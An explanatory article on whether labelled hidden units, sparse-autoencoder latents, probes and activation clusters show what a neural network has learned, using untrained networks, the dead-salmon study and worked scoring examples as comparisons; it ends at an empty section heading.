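# Untrained-network baselines for interpretability: do labelled hidden units and activation clusters show what a network has learned?

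## Hidden units, activations and three meanings of a real feature

Interpretability research studies the inner workings of artificial neural networks, the kind of program behind image classifiers and language models. Much of it involves naming a network's internal parts. A researcher looks at the inputs that make one part respond strongly, notices that they are all legal documents or all faces, and concludes that the part stands for law or for faces. An untrained-network baseline tests that conclusion by repeating the whole procedure on a network of the same design that has not been trained, then comparing the results. The procedure often produces sensible-looking names for the untrained network too, and researchers disagree about how much of the original conclusion still holds when it does.

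### A network with two hidden units

For example, a small network could classify sentences as legal or sporting. Its two inputs are how often the words "plaintiff" and "goal" occur in a sentence. A *hidden unit* is a number that the network computes on the way from input to output, and this network has two. To compute each one, it multiplies each input by a number called a *weight*, adds the products, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. The output is a weighted sum of the two hidden units, where a result above zero means "legal" and one below zero means "sport".

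Before training, a computer draws the weights at random, usually from a simple distribution. This step is called *random initialisation*. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) drew their networks' starting weights uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1. Suppose such a draw gives unit 1 a weight of 0.08 for "plaintiff" and −0.03 for "goal", and gives unit 2 weights of −0.05 and 0.06 for the same words. A sentence with two plaintiffs and no goals puts unit 1 at 0.16, while unit 2 stays at zero because its sum is −0.10. A sentence with three goals and no plaintiffs puts unit 1 at zero and unit 2 at 0.18.

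The *activation vector* of the legal sentence is (0.16, 0), and that of the sporting sentence is (0, 0.18). Both are points in a plane with one axis for each unit's activation. This plane is the *activation space*. A layer of a language model has hundreds or thousands of units, and its activation space likewise has one dimension per unit.

*Training* changes the weights in many small steps, each of which makes the output a little less wrong on examples with known answers. If the random weights from the hidden units to the output are 0.02 and 0.07, both sentences score above zero and the network labels everything legal. If training then moves these two weights to 1 and −1 and changes nothing else, the legal sentence scores 0.16 and the sporting one −0.18, so the network labels both correctly. Anyone who inspects it will correctly find a "legal" unit and may well credit training with it, although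 the unit was already there before training. A less lucky draw of random weights would have given units that respond to both words. Some real systems are also trained this way. Zhang and Bowman point to a tradition called reservoir computing, in which engineers leave a random network as it is and train only the final read-out. It has been used for speech recognition and time-series prediction.

### Clusters, probes, latents and attribution maps

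A *cluster* is a group of inputs whose activation vectors lie close together. If a hundred legal sentences have vectors near (0.16, 0) and a hundred sports sentences have vectors near (0, 0.18), they form two clusters. A researcher can then look for what the sentences in each cluster have in common.

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activation vectors, without changing the network. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) describes the usual case, in which the probe receives the activation vector of a sentence and predicts the tense of the main verb. Researchers take high accuracy as evidence that the vector encodes tense.

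Single units are often hard to name because they respond to several unrelated things. One proposed explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than its activation space has dimensions by giving each feature a direction instead of its own unit. On the sheet of paper, three arrows 120 degrees apart could stand for three topics, which would rarely interfere with one another as long as few sentences concern two of them at once.

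A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It rebuilds an activation vector x as a sum,

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ,

in which the d's are directions in activation space and the z's measure how active each direction is for the input at hand. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and also penalises activity, so that nearly all the z's are zero for any one input. Each z, together with its direction, is a *latent*. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used 73,728 latents for one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B, which comes to 32 for every dimension of the layer. Researchers label latents much as they label hidden units.

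An *attribution map* scores each part of one particular input by how much it mattered to the output. Suppose the small network receives a sentence with one "plaintiff" and one "goal" and outputs 0.04, which means "legal". The output would have been −0.06 without "plaintiff" and 0.08 without "goal", so a map built from these differences gives "plaintiff" a score of +0.10 and "goal" −0.04. These scores explain one decision, whereas calling unit 1 the legal unit is a *content ascription*, a claim about how the unit behaves over all the sentences it might receive. Someone can get the scores right without knowing what the hidden units stand for, so evidence for an attribution map is not yet evidence for a content ascription.

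### Present, learned, used

Someone who calls the legal unit "a real feature" of the network could mean any of three things. Information is *present* if it can be read off the activations. It is *learned* if training put it there. It is *used* if the network relies on it to produce its output. In the small network, the legal content of unit 1 is present and used but not learned.

Each claim needs its own evidence. A good label or an accurate probe is evidence that a feature is "present". To show that it is "learned", the natural comparison is with the same network before training. To show that it is "used", the researcher has to intervene, for example by setting unit 1 to zero, which drops the score of the legal sentence from 0.16 to zero. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) relies on interventions of this sort, such as overwriting activations in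 the middle of a computation, because probes and visualisations can reveal structure that the network does not use. Some philosophers make use part of the definition of "represent". Harding's Use criterion, set out in *Representation in large language models* (2025), requires that the system use the information in its activations to perform the task in question, so a pattern that is merely present does not count as a representation.

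Zhang and Bowman showed that a network's hidden states can contain information it did not learn. They studied LSTMs, which read a sentence word by word and update a hidden state at each step. They trained a classifier to identify a neighbouring word from the hidden state at one word, choosing among about a thousand candidates. The classifier did better on untrained LSTMs than on any trained one, whether the training task was translation, language modelling or something else. The hidden states therefore carried the neighbours' identity before training, and training, if anything, made it harder to recover. Something similar holds for single units. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports that in one layer of an untrained image network, about 250 of 43,264 units (averaged over 100 random networks) respond significantly more to faces than to other images.

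Ravichander and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which a network learns a feature but does not use it. Their task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They built a training set in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with any decision. A probe still recovered tense from networks trained on this set with 78 to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was at most two points higher for networks trained on an ordinary sample of the same size.

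The likely source was the word embeddings, lists of numbers for each word that came from earlier training on other text. On the ordinary data, the probe reached 75 to 84% with networks that started from such embeddings, but only 60 to 63% with networks that started from random ones. So most of the information did come from training, but from earlier training that other people had done for another purpose. The experiment doesn't quite show that tense was "not used", because Ravichander and colleagues showed only that the task gave the networks no reason to rely on it, not that it never affected an output.

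*Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes research on units in image classifiers that respond to a single class of object. These units once seemed a promising way to understand the network. Leavitt and Morcos then found that such selectivity harms performance, and Ranadive and colleagues traced it to a leftover from early training. Training therefore produced units that the finished network does not need.

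The central question is which of the three claims loses its support when an analysis that succeeds on a trained network also succeeds on an untrained one. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports this result for the latents of sparse autoencoders, a modern interpretability tool.

Untrained baselines most directly challenge the claim that a feature is "learned". If an analysis would have succeeded without any training, its success is no reason to credit training. The feature may still be learned, since training may have sharpened what was there or rebuilt it in another form. The claim that the feature is "used" is unaffected, because labels, clusters and probes never supported it. The claim that it is "present" usually survives, but Biderman and colleagues raise the possibility that the structure an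 analysis finds comes from the researchers' minds rather than from the input data or the network's processing. A label that exists only in the labeller's mind doesn't support even "present", the weakest of the three claims. Whether a feature that is present but unlearned should be called spurious is a philosophical dispute.

### The dead salmon

The best-known precedent for this kind of check comes from brain imaging. According to Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, Craig Bennett and colleagues were testing fMRI protocols in 2005 when they scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations. When Bennett ran a standard analysis on the data in 2008, parts of the salmon appeared to respond. The 2009 poster by Bennett, Baird and colleagues, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, reports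 that 16 of 8,064 voxels, the small cubes into which a scan divides a brain, were significantly more active during the photographs than during rest.

The cause was uncorrected multiple comparisons. The analysis tested every voxel separately, at a threshold that pure noise passes one time in a thousand, so some 8,000 tests should produce about eight false alarms. Signals in neighbouring voxels also rise and fall together, so false alarms tend to form clumps that look like brain regions. Once the team corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at much laxer thresholds. Most researchers already made such corrections, and the salmon study was meant for those who did not. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues counted 193 of 260 fMRI studies in the 2008 volume of *NeuroImage* that made them.

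The design of the salmon study also applies to neural networks. The team ran a complete analysis on an object that certainly lacked what they were testing for, and the analysis found it anyway. Such an object is a *null model*, and an untrained network serves as one for claims about learning. Stricter statistics remove the salmon's signal because it was noise. But an untrained network passes on real structure from its input, and no correction for the number of tests will remove that. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) therefore treats the salmon as the easy case. The harder cases are findings that score far above chance but no higher than those from a randomised network.

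### Better than guessing, or better than an untrained network

A *chance baseline* is the score that blind guessing would get, for instance by always naming the most common answer. An *untrained-network baseline* is the score that the same analysis gets on a network with the same design and inputs but random weights. A result can be well above the chance baseline without exceeding the untrained-network baseline.

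Méloux and colleagues ran both comparisons on BERT, a widely studied language model. They trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews, using 1,000 sentences, and did the same on 100 randomly re-initialised copies of the model. Every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none differed reliably from the random copies. Beating guessing was therefore almost no evidence of learning. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since 1,000 sentences is a small sample and its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers.

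The same team then probed for parts of speech. This time the middle layers of BERT scored reliably higher than the random copies, but their lead over the copies was much smaller than their lead over guessing. Much of the information about whether a word is a noun or a verb is in the word itself and is still there after random layers have processed it, so only the trained network's lead over the random copies can count as a sign of learning.

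That lead can be large. When *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023) compared two trained multilingual models with random versions of them, the random versions clearly beat the most-common-answer baseline but fell far short of the trained models. The lead also depends on the property. The random sentence encoders in Wieting and Kiela's *No Training Required* (2019) competed well with trained ones mainly when the task was essentially to spot certain words.

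Probing results depend on the probe as well as the network, because the probe also learns from labelled data. When the probe was trained on all the available data, Zhang and Bowman's untrained LSTMs came within 3 percentage points of the best trained model at identifying parts of speech, and within 8 at a harder grammatical tagging task. With 1% of that data, they fell below every trained model, and even below the simple rule of giving each word its most frequent tag. Zhang and Bowman's explanation is that a probe with plenty of examples can memorise which combinations of neighbouring words go with which tag. Untrained LSTMs preserve the neighbours' identities very well, so a large training set for the probe inflates their scores.

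## Labelling a hidden unit from the examples that activate it

Labelling starts with a hidden unit and no fixed idea of what it responds to, whereas a probe looks for a property the researcher chose in advance. The researcher runs a dataset through the network, ranks the inputs by the unit's activation, reads the top ones and writes down what they have in common. A careful researcher then scores how well this label predicts the unit's activation on inputs not used to write it. None of these steps depends on training, so researchers can also apply them to an untrained network. But the comparison between the two networks is only as reliable as the labels and scores, which are already problematic for trained networks.

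### From activations to a label

A researcher first chooses a dataset, which partly determines which units they can label. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) labelled latents of sparse autoencoders for the language model Gemma 2 9B. They ran 10 million *tokens* (words and word fragments) of general text through the model. In the larger autoencoders, which had about 131,000 latents per layer, 15% of the latents never activated on this text, compared with only 1% on a collection closer to the autoencoders' training data.

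The researcher also has to decide how many examples to read, and from which part of the ranking. Researchers usually choose the *top-activating examples*, the inputs on which the unit takes its highest values, because there are few of them and they tend to show the pattern most clearly. They can instead sample from the whole range of activations, including weak ones. Paulo and colleagues used 40 passages of 32 tokens for each latent, spread over the whole range. They expected passages this short to miss latents that respond to longer stretches of text.

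The last step is to write the label, which people used to do but language models now often do. In 2023, OpenAI found that GPT-4 wrote worse labels than people did. A year later, Paulo and colleagues found that labels from two newer models, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about as well as a person's.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing scores

The language model GPT-2 XL has 307,200 hidden units of the kind researchers label, too many for people to read through. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) therefore automated both the labelling and the testing of labels in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. The team ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 XL and gave GPT-4 the 20 that activated a unit most, with the activation at each token. GPT-4 wrote a short label for the unit. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then received only the label and a new text, and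 predicted the unit's activation at every token. *Automated Interpretability*, course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), describes these steps.

The *simulation score* is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations. Suppose a unit has activations 0, 0, 8, 0 on the four words "the tired plaintiff left". A simulator that predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 gets a correlation of 1, because correlation does not depend on scale. If it puts the 10 on "tired" instead, the correlation is −0.33. In practice the calculation runs over many texts at once.

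OpenAI reported that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly. Just over 1,000 units, about one in 300, had labels that scored 0.8 or more. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied the same method to latents and printed the first five labels from one layer. The label "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, one about the letter W scored 0.55, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. All three sound plausible, so plausibility is a poor guide to how well a label fits.

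Most units are active so rarely that a random sample of text may contain hardly any activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored labels on a mixture of top-activating and random texts, and Cunningham and colleagues used this *top-and-random* version too. It makes the test practical, but it gives the strongest activations far more weight than they have in ordinary text. The score also rises if researchers can search for a high-scoring direction. Atkinson and Feucht report that units in one layer averaged 0.147, whereas directions that Bills and colleagues had adjusted step by step to be easy to label averaged 0.718.

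Paulo and colleagues proposed tests that need less computation and treat a label as a yes-or-no prediction. In *detection*, a language model receives the label and five texts in shuffled order, and answers 1 or 0 for whether each text fits the label. In *fuzzing*, the texts have certain words marked, which may or may not be the words on which the latent was active, and the model answers whether the marks fit the label. Both scores are the share of correct answers, with equal numbers of activating and non-activating examples, so guessing scores about 0.5. In one set of experiments, random labels had a median of 0.51 on both tests, while the latents' own labels had medians of about 0.75.

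The scores for a single label can differ sharply. A label about verbs that link a subject to further information scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. The scoring model could confirm that a marked verb was of the right kind, but such verbs are so common that it could not use the label to pick out the right sentences. A label about web addresses scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, because the simulator had to predict which part of each address activated the latent. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score. When they compared the scores with human ratings of 81 labels, fuzzing had the highest rank correlation (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59).

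### What a score of 85% can hide

Suppose a researcher uses the label "legal terms" to predict whether the unit will be active on each of 100 held-out texts. The unit is active on 50 texts, and the researcher predicts 45 of these correctly. Of the 50 texts where the unit is inactive, the researcher predicts 40 correctly and wrongly predicts activity on 10. *Accuracy*, the share of all predictions that are right, is (45 + 40)/100, or 85%. *Recall*, the share of texts activating the unit that the researcher predicted would do so, is 45/50, or 90%. *Precision*, the share of "active" predictions that are right, is 45/55, or 82%.

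Now suppose the unit is active on only 1% of ordinary text, while the label's recall stays the same and it still gives false alarms on a fifth of inactive texts. The counts for 10,000 texts are then very different, with 100 active texts and 1,980 false alarms.

| | Active on 50 of 100 texts | Active on 100 of 10,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Active, and predicted active | 45 | 90 |
| Active, but missed | 5 | 10 |
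| Inactive, but predicted active | 10 | 1,980 |
| Inactive, and predicted inactive | 40 | 7,920 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 80% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Precision | 82% | 4% |

Accuracy hardly changes, but 96% of the label's "active" predictions are now wrong. A useless label that always predicts "inactive" would be 99% accurate. The correlation between prediction and activity, with each coded as 0 or 1, falls from 0.70 to 0.17. Much of a good top-and-random score can therefore come from the mixture of texts.

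Tests with half the texts active are normal. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), for example, used 50 activating and 50 random texts for its detection and fuzzing scores. Paulo and colleagues estimate that most latents are active on less than 0.1% of their data, so the correction for real text is even larger than in the table. If r is the recall, f the share of inactive texts that raise a false alarm and p the share of texts on which the unit is active, then

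precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

If a researcher reports a label's recall (r) and false-alarm rate (f) separately, readers can work out its precision for any share (p) of texts that activate the unit. But 50 inactive texts are too few to measure a small f. When p is 0.1% and r is 90%, precision is 47% if f is 0.1%, but only 8% if f is 1%. At either rate, the label would probably produce no false alarms on 50 inactive texts.

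Random inactive texts also make the test too easy. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that activates on "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". The label "the word stop" is too broad, but few random texts contain the word, so the test would seldom expose the mistake. Paulo and colleagues suggest drawing the inactive texts from those that activate similar latents, which would make such mistakes easier to detect. However, the measured precision would then apply to the chosen texts rather than to ordinary ones.

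High recall alone doesn't show that a label is correct either, because a broad enough label covers every input that activates the unit. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a unit that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The labels "animal" and "pet" both have perfect recall, even though "animal" also covers the three animals that aren't pets. High precision doesn't rule out a label that is too narrow, since "dog" applies only to pictures that activate the unit but misses the cat.

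### Labels that fit only the top examples

A label written from a unit's top-activating examples can describe those examples well but be wrong about the rest of the unit's activity. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent whose top examples were all about buffers, in the sense of things that separate or protect. A label written from these examples scored 0.74 on detection. A second label, written from examples across the whole activation range, also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, and scored 0.93. Over more than 500 latents, labels from top examples did worse on average, mainly because they missed weaker activations, which a test on top examples alone would not have revealed.

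Sampling examples from the whole range of activations sometimes produces a worse label. For a latent that responds to food and leftovers, the top examples produced a label that scored 0.89, while examples from the whole range produced a vague one about prepositions, articles and words for quantity, which scored 0.54. Weak activations may be noise or may belong to a second pattern, and the person or model writing the label cannot easily tell which.

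The labels from Bills and colleagues also did badly on a stricter test, which checked whether a unit activates on all and only the texts its label describes. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, found high error rates even for the most confident labels.

Some latents can't be labelled well from the examples that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words related to reputation. Its effect on the output is easy to describe, but the inputs that activate it have no simple pattern in common. To find such a latent's meaning, a researcher has to change its activation and observe the output. The claim that a feature is "used" requires the same kind of evidence.

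### The BERT illusion

Labels can also change with the dataset. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ranked sentences by how strongly they activated individual units in BERT's final layer. On questions from Quora, the top sentences for unit 221 asked about the meanings of songs. On sentences from Wikipedia, the unit's top examples described historical events, and most opened with a date. On sentences from novels, the top examples showed characters taking things out of bags and pockets. Each dataset on its own would have led to a clear but different label for the unit.

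To find out how common this was, the team assembled sets of ten from 624,712 sentences in four collections. They made 25 sets from the top examples of randomly chosen units, 33 from the top examples of random directions in activation space, and 29 by drawing sentences at random. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set without knowing which kind it was. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from units, 82% of those from random directions and 14% of those drawn at random. On average, a unit had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

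The units easily beat the random sets, which serve as a chance baseline, but had no advantage over the random directions, which are a stricter comparison. The patterns were therefore not evidence that BERT uses single units to represent single concepts. They may still depend on training, because training has shaped the activation space that the random directions pass through. Only repeating the exercise on an untrained BERT could show whether they do.

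Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes of the illusion. First, the collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so a direction's top sentences in one collection are unrelated to its top sentences in another. Second, sentences with similar content lie close together, so the top examples for almost any direction are likely to include a group of neighbours with something in common. Sets of top examples with a pattern did resemble a sentence's nearest neighbours more than sets without one did. The difference was statistically clear, but both similarity values were close to zero on a scale that runs to 1, so it is hard to say how much of the illusion this explains. Third, annotators differ in how many patterns they find, with one finding about 0.56 per direction and another 1.6.

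The obvious remedy is to use several datasets, and some patterns do hold across them. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted how often common words appeared as a unit's activation rose. For about 2% of unit-word pairs, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily in all four datasets, which would almost never happen by chance. Using a single mixed dataset takes less work. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used the Pile, a large text dataset assembled from many smaller ones, and checked that each unit's top examples came from at least two of them. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a unit reached its highest activations in only one kind of text.

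### Selectivity measures that disagree

Researchers studying image networks often measure how selective a unit is for a known category instead of writing a label for it. The result depends heavily on which selectivity measure they use. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several measures on AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories.

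One of its units appears to detect monarch butterflies. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 show a monarch, a precision of 0.98. An earlier study had called any unit above 0.75 an "object detector". But 1,241 of the 721,536 images show monarchs, so those 59 amount to a recall of only 5%, and 72 monarch images did not activate the unit at all. With a lower threshold the unit finds far more monarchs, but more than 99% of the images above the threshold show something else. As in the worked example, the category is rare, so even a low false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than hits.

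Another common measure compares a unit's mean activation on a category, μ, with its mean on everything else, ν, using the score (μ − ν)/(μ + ν). In *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, Gale, Blything and colleagues (2019) show that a unit that responds to a single image in a category and to nothing else gets a perfect score, the same as one that responds to the whole category. Of the 2,239 units they tested in one layer, 1,487 scored above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common category among the 100 images that activated it most was orangutans, at 14%.

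The 2020 study concludes that such networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. That conclusion depends on how selective a unit must be to count as a "detector", as Gale and colleagues acknowledge. They accept that the butterfly unit responds to something more common in images of monarchs than in other images. Reporting recall together with false alarms, or plotting all the activations, shows this partial selectivity but doesn't settle how much selectivity to require.

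### How stable the scores are

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct recent test of automatic scores. They scored about 250 latents from each of two language models, then repeated the scoring after changing one choice at a time: the text collection, the random draw of activating examples, the model that wrote the labels or the wording of the labels. For each choice they calculated an *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents. It is 1 if every latent keeps its score and about 0 if the scores are reshuffled each time.

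Rewording the labels made little difference to detection scores, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.93 for the two models. Drawing new examples from the same collection lowered the correlations to 0.18 and 0.07 for detection, and to slightly below zero for simulation. The ten best-scoring latents in one draw and the ten best in another had about as many in common as two random selections of ten from 250 would, which is fewer than one on average. Fuzzing scores were more consistent between draws, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.16, but they were the only scores that changed much with rewording. In every case, these choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the design of the autoencoder did, although researchers often use the scores to compare designs.

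The study used only one layer of each model and a single scoring model. It also sampled only 10,000 texts of 32 tokens from each collection, about a thirtieth of what Paulo and colleagues used, so many latents had few activating examples to draw from. Larger samples might well give steadier scores. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend that researchers repeat the scoring on several random draws and treat an intraclass correlation below 0.5 as a warning. A score that passes this check is repeatable, but the label could still be too broad, or the unit could have had the same label before training.

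Average scores over many latents varied less across text collections than the scores of individual latents. For the smaller model, the mean detection score ranged from 0.66 to 0.69 across four collections, and the mean simulation score from 0.57 to 0.71. Comparing the average scores of a trained and an untrained network is therefore more reliable than making a claim about any particular latent. But both networks need to be run on the same texts, because a gap of 0.1 between their mean simulation scores could come from the choice of text alone.

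## Clustering hidden activations and giving the clusters content

Unlike labelling, which describes one unit at a time, clustering sorts whole activation vectors into groups, so it can find patterns spread over many units. Connectionists, researchers who modelled the mind with small neural networks in the 1980s, relied on this method, and philosophers based theories of mental content on their results.

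### Hierarchical clustering and k-means

Suppose a layer has one hidden unit, and five sentences give it activations of 1, 2, 4, 11 and 12. *Hierarchical clustering* starts with each sentence in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. It merges 1 with 2 and 11 with 12, because the activations in each pair are 1 apart. Then 4 joins the cluster of 1 and 2, and the two remaining clusters merge. The result is a tree, or *dendrogram*, in which the height of each join shows how far apart the two clusters were. The researcher cuts the tree at some height to get separate groups.

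Clustering also needs a rule for measuring the distance between clusters with several members. *Complete linkage* uses the distance between the two farthest members, one from each cluster, so the last merge in the example happens at 11, the distance from 1 to 12. *Single linkage* uses the two closest members instead, so the same merge happens at 7, the distance from 4 to 11. On larger datasets the two rules can produce quite different groups, because single linkage can put distant activations in the same cluster if a chain of close neighbours connects them.

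In *k-means*, the researcher chooses the number of clusters, k, in advance. The algorithm places k centres, often at random, assigns every point to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the mean of its points. It repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. With k = 2 and centres starting at 1 and 2, the first round leaves 1 by itself and groups the other four points, which moves the second centre to 7.25. Now 2 and 4 are closer to the first centre, so they join its cluster. The centres move to 2.33 and 11.5 and stay there. Other starting points can lead to other groupings, so researchers usually run k-means several times and keep the grouping whose points lie closest to their centres overall.

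With more than one hidden unit, the measure of distance matters too. For the activation vectors (1, 0), (10, 0) and (0, 1), straight-line distance, called *Euclidean*, puts the first vector much closer to the third (1.4) than to the second (9). *Cosine distance* compares only directions, so the distance between the first two is zero. The scale of each unit also matters. If one unit varies between 0 and 100 and the others between 0 and 1, Euclidean distances depend almost entirely on that unit. Rescaling all units to the same spread fixes this, but it gives a unit that carries mostly noise as much weight as one that carries the network's answer.

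### Clusters that are not in the data

K-means returns k clusters whether or not the data has any. Given six evenly spaced activations, 1 to 6, and starting centres at 1 and 6, it divides them into 1–3 and 4–6. Hierarchical clustering also produces a tree from any data.

A common check is the *silhouette score*. For each point, let a be its mean distance to the other members of its cluster, and b its mean distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The point's score is

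s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

which is close to 1 for a point well inside a separate cluster, about 0 for a point on a border and negative for a point that would fit better elsewhere. The average score is 0.82 for the five sentences and 0.51 for the six evenly spaced points. The order is right, but someone who saw only the 0.51 might well take it for moderate evidence of clusters. So the silhouette score needs a null model of its own, for instance the score that k-means gets on points scattered evenly over the same range. Researchers also use the score to choose k, by trying several values and keeping the best. That procedure can never conclude that the data forms a single cluster, because the score is only defined for two or more.

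A good silhouette score is evidence that the activation vectors really do form groups, but not that training formed them.

K-means assigns each input to exactly one cluster, so an article about a footballer who sues his club can't belong to both a legal cluster and a sports cluster. It approximates an activation vector by the centre of its cluster, which is equivalent to a sparse autoencoder's sum with one z set to 1 and all the others to 0. A sparse autoencoder lets several z's be active at once, each to its own degree, so the article can activate both a legal latent and a sports latent. The researcher still chooses the number of latents, as with k, so the number of latents in use doesn't show how many features the network has, just as k doesn't show how many clusters it has.

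### Spelling, sonar and word classes

NETtalk, a network from 1987, learned to pronounce written English. It read a window of seven letters and produced the sound of the middle one. In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, Sejnowski and Rosenberg analysed a version with 80 hidden units that got 95% of the sounds right on 1,000 common words. A few units had an obvious role, including one that responded only to vowels, but most took part in several patterns, so Sejnowski and Rosenberg turned to clustering. For each pairing of a letter with a sound, such as "c" pronounced as "k", they averaged the activation vectors over the training words. They then clustered the 79 averaged vectors hierarchically, using Euclidean distance and complete linkage.

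The tree separated vowels from consonants completely. Vowel pairings with the same letter tended to group together, while consonant pairings grouped more by how similar they sounded. The analysis gave almost the same tree for three networks that had started from different random weights, even though their trained weights were completely different. Sejnowski and Rosenberg concluded that the similarities between such networks lie in patterns over groups of units, and suggested that neuroscientists look for such patterns in brains.

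Three random starts make it unlikely that the tree was an accident of one set of initial weights. They don't show that training produced the split between vowels and consonants, because all three networks received the same words and the analysis included no untrained network. English vowels and consonants tend to have different neighbours, and NETtalk's input includes the neighbouring letters, so some of the split may already have been in the input. Averaging also contributed to the tree, because it turned each pairing into a single point before clustering, whether or not its individual vectors lay close together.

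Gorman and Sejnowski (1988) trained a network to distinguish sonar echoes from a metal cylinder, which stood in for a mine, from those of a similarly shaped rock. They clustered the hidden layer's responses to the echoes and related the clusters to properties of the signal, such as its bandwidth. Elman (1990) trained a network to predict the next word in simple sentences. He averaged the hidden vectors for each word and clustered the averages into a tree, which separated nouns from verbs and, among the nouns, living things from objects. Elman concluded that the network had learned classes of words from word order alone. Like the NETtalk analysis, neither study compared the trained network with an untrained one. This omission is serious for Elman's analysis because recurrent networks can form clusters before any training.

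*Learning the hidden structure of speech* (1988) trained networks on a series of speech recognition tasks and found that the clusters in their internal representations corresponded to accepted units of speech only some of the time. This is mildly reassuring, because an analyst who could read any result as a success would never have reported a mismatch.

### Churchland's activation space, and Fodor and Lepore's objection

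The philosopher Paul Churchland based a theory of mental representation on results like these. Townsend (2023) distinguishes two versions of the theory in *Representation in Neural Networks*, a thesis that tests several such theories on small networks. In the earlier version, each hidden unit measures some property of the input, and the coordinates of an activation vector determine its content. For example, a point in a colour space represents a particular colour because of its values on three axes, each standing for a range of wavelengths.

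Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that if content depends on coordinates, it is impossible to tell when two networks represent the same thing. Someone would first have to match each axis in one network with an axis in the other, and there may be no such match, especially if the networks have different numbers of units. A theory of mind must at least explain when two thoughts have the same content, because two people can share a thought even though no two brains have the same connections or patterns of activity.

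Churchland replied in 1998 that content depends on relative rather than absolute position in activation space. He called the average of a category's activation vectors its *prototype*. Similar categories should have prototypes that lie close together, and an unusual member of a category should lie far from the category's prototype. On this view, two networks represent a subject alike if their prototypes form the same shape, even if its position and orientation in activation space differ.

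His main example was a face-recognition network built by Garrison Cottrell and trained on 64 photographs of eleven people and 13 photographs without faces. Its activation space had a region for faces, divided into male and female parts, with ambiguous faces near the border. Townsend reports that the hidden layer first learned only to compress and rebuild the photographs, and that later training on names and gender set the connections from the hidden layer to the output. The gender labels therefore can't have created the male and female regions, which must come from the photographs and from learning to compress them. An untrained network could show how much of the division comes from the photographs alone.

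Aarre Laakso and Cottrell turned the reply to Fodor and Lepore into a measurement. They ran the same inputs through two networks, calculated the distance between every pair of activation vectors in each, and correlated the two lists of distances. If three inputs lie 3, 4 and 5 apart in one network and 30, 40 and 50 apart in the other, the correlation is 1, even if one layer has two units and the other two hundred. Shifting, rotating or uniformly stretching either space does not change the correlation.

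Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort colour samples into five colours from the light the samples reflect. The hidden layers of networks with the same input coding had correlations above 0.9, and networks with three to ten hidden units also agreed at about 0.9. The correlation between the hidden layer and the input was only 0.2 to 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell took as a sign that the networks had reorganised the colours rather than copied the input. Townsend repeated the experiments with similar results. The low correlation makes it unlikely that the networks agreed only because they shared an input, although any layer with a non-linear step, even an untrained one, distorts distances somewhat.

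The measurement answers the objection that nobody could compare content across networks, but it doesn't determine what the content is. If five hues are spaced evenly around a circle, moving every hue one place round leaves all the distances between them unchanged, so distances alone cannot identify the red point. The researcher knows which point is red because red samples produced it. Points in a less regular arrangement are easier to identify. Townsend cites a brain-imaging study by Raizada and Connolly, who matched unlabelled activity patterns to eight categories using only the similarities between patterns, and got 44 of 48 labels right across six people. The list of eight possible labels still came from outside the brain data.

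### Shea's clusters and the role of training

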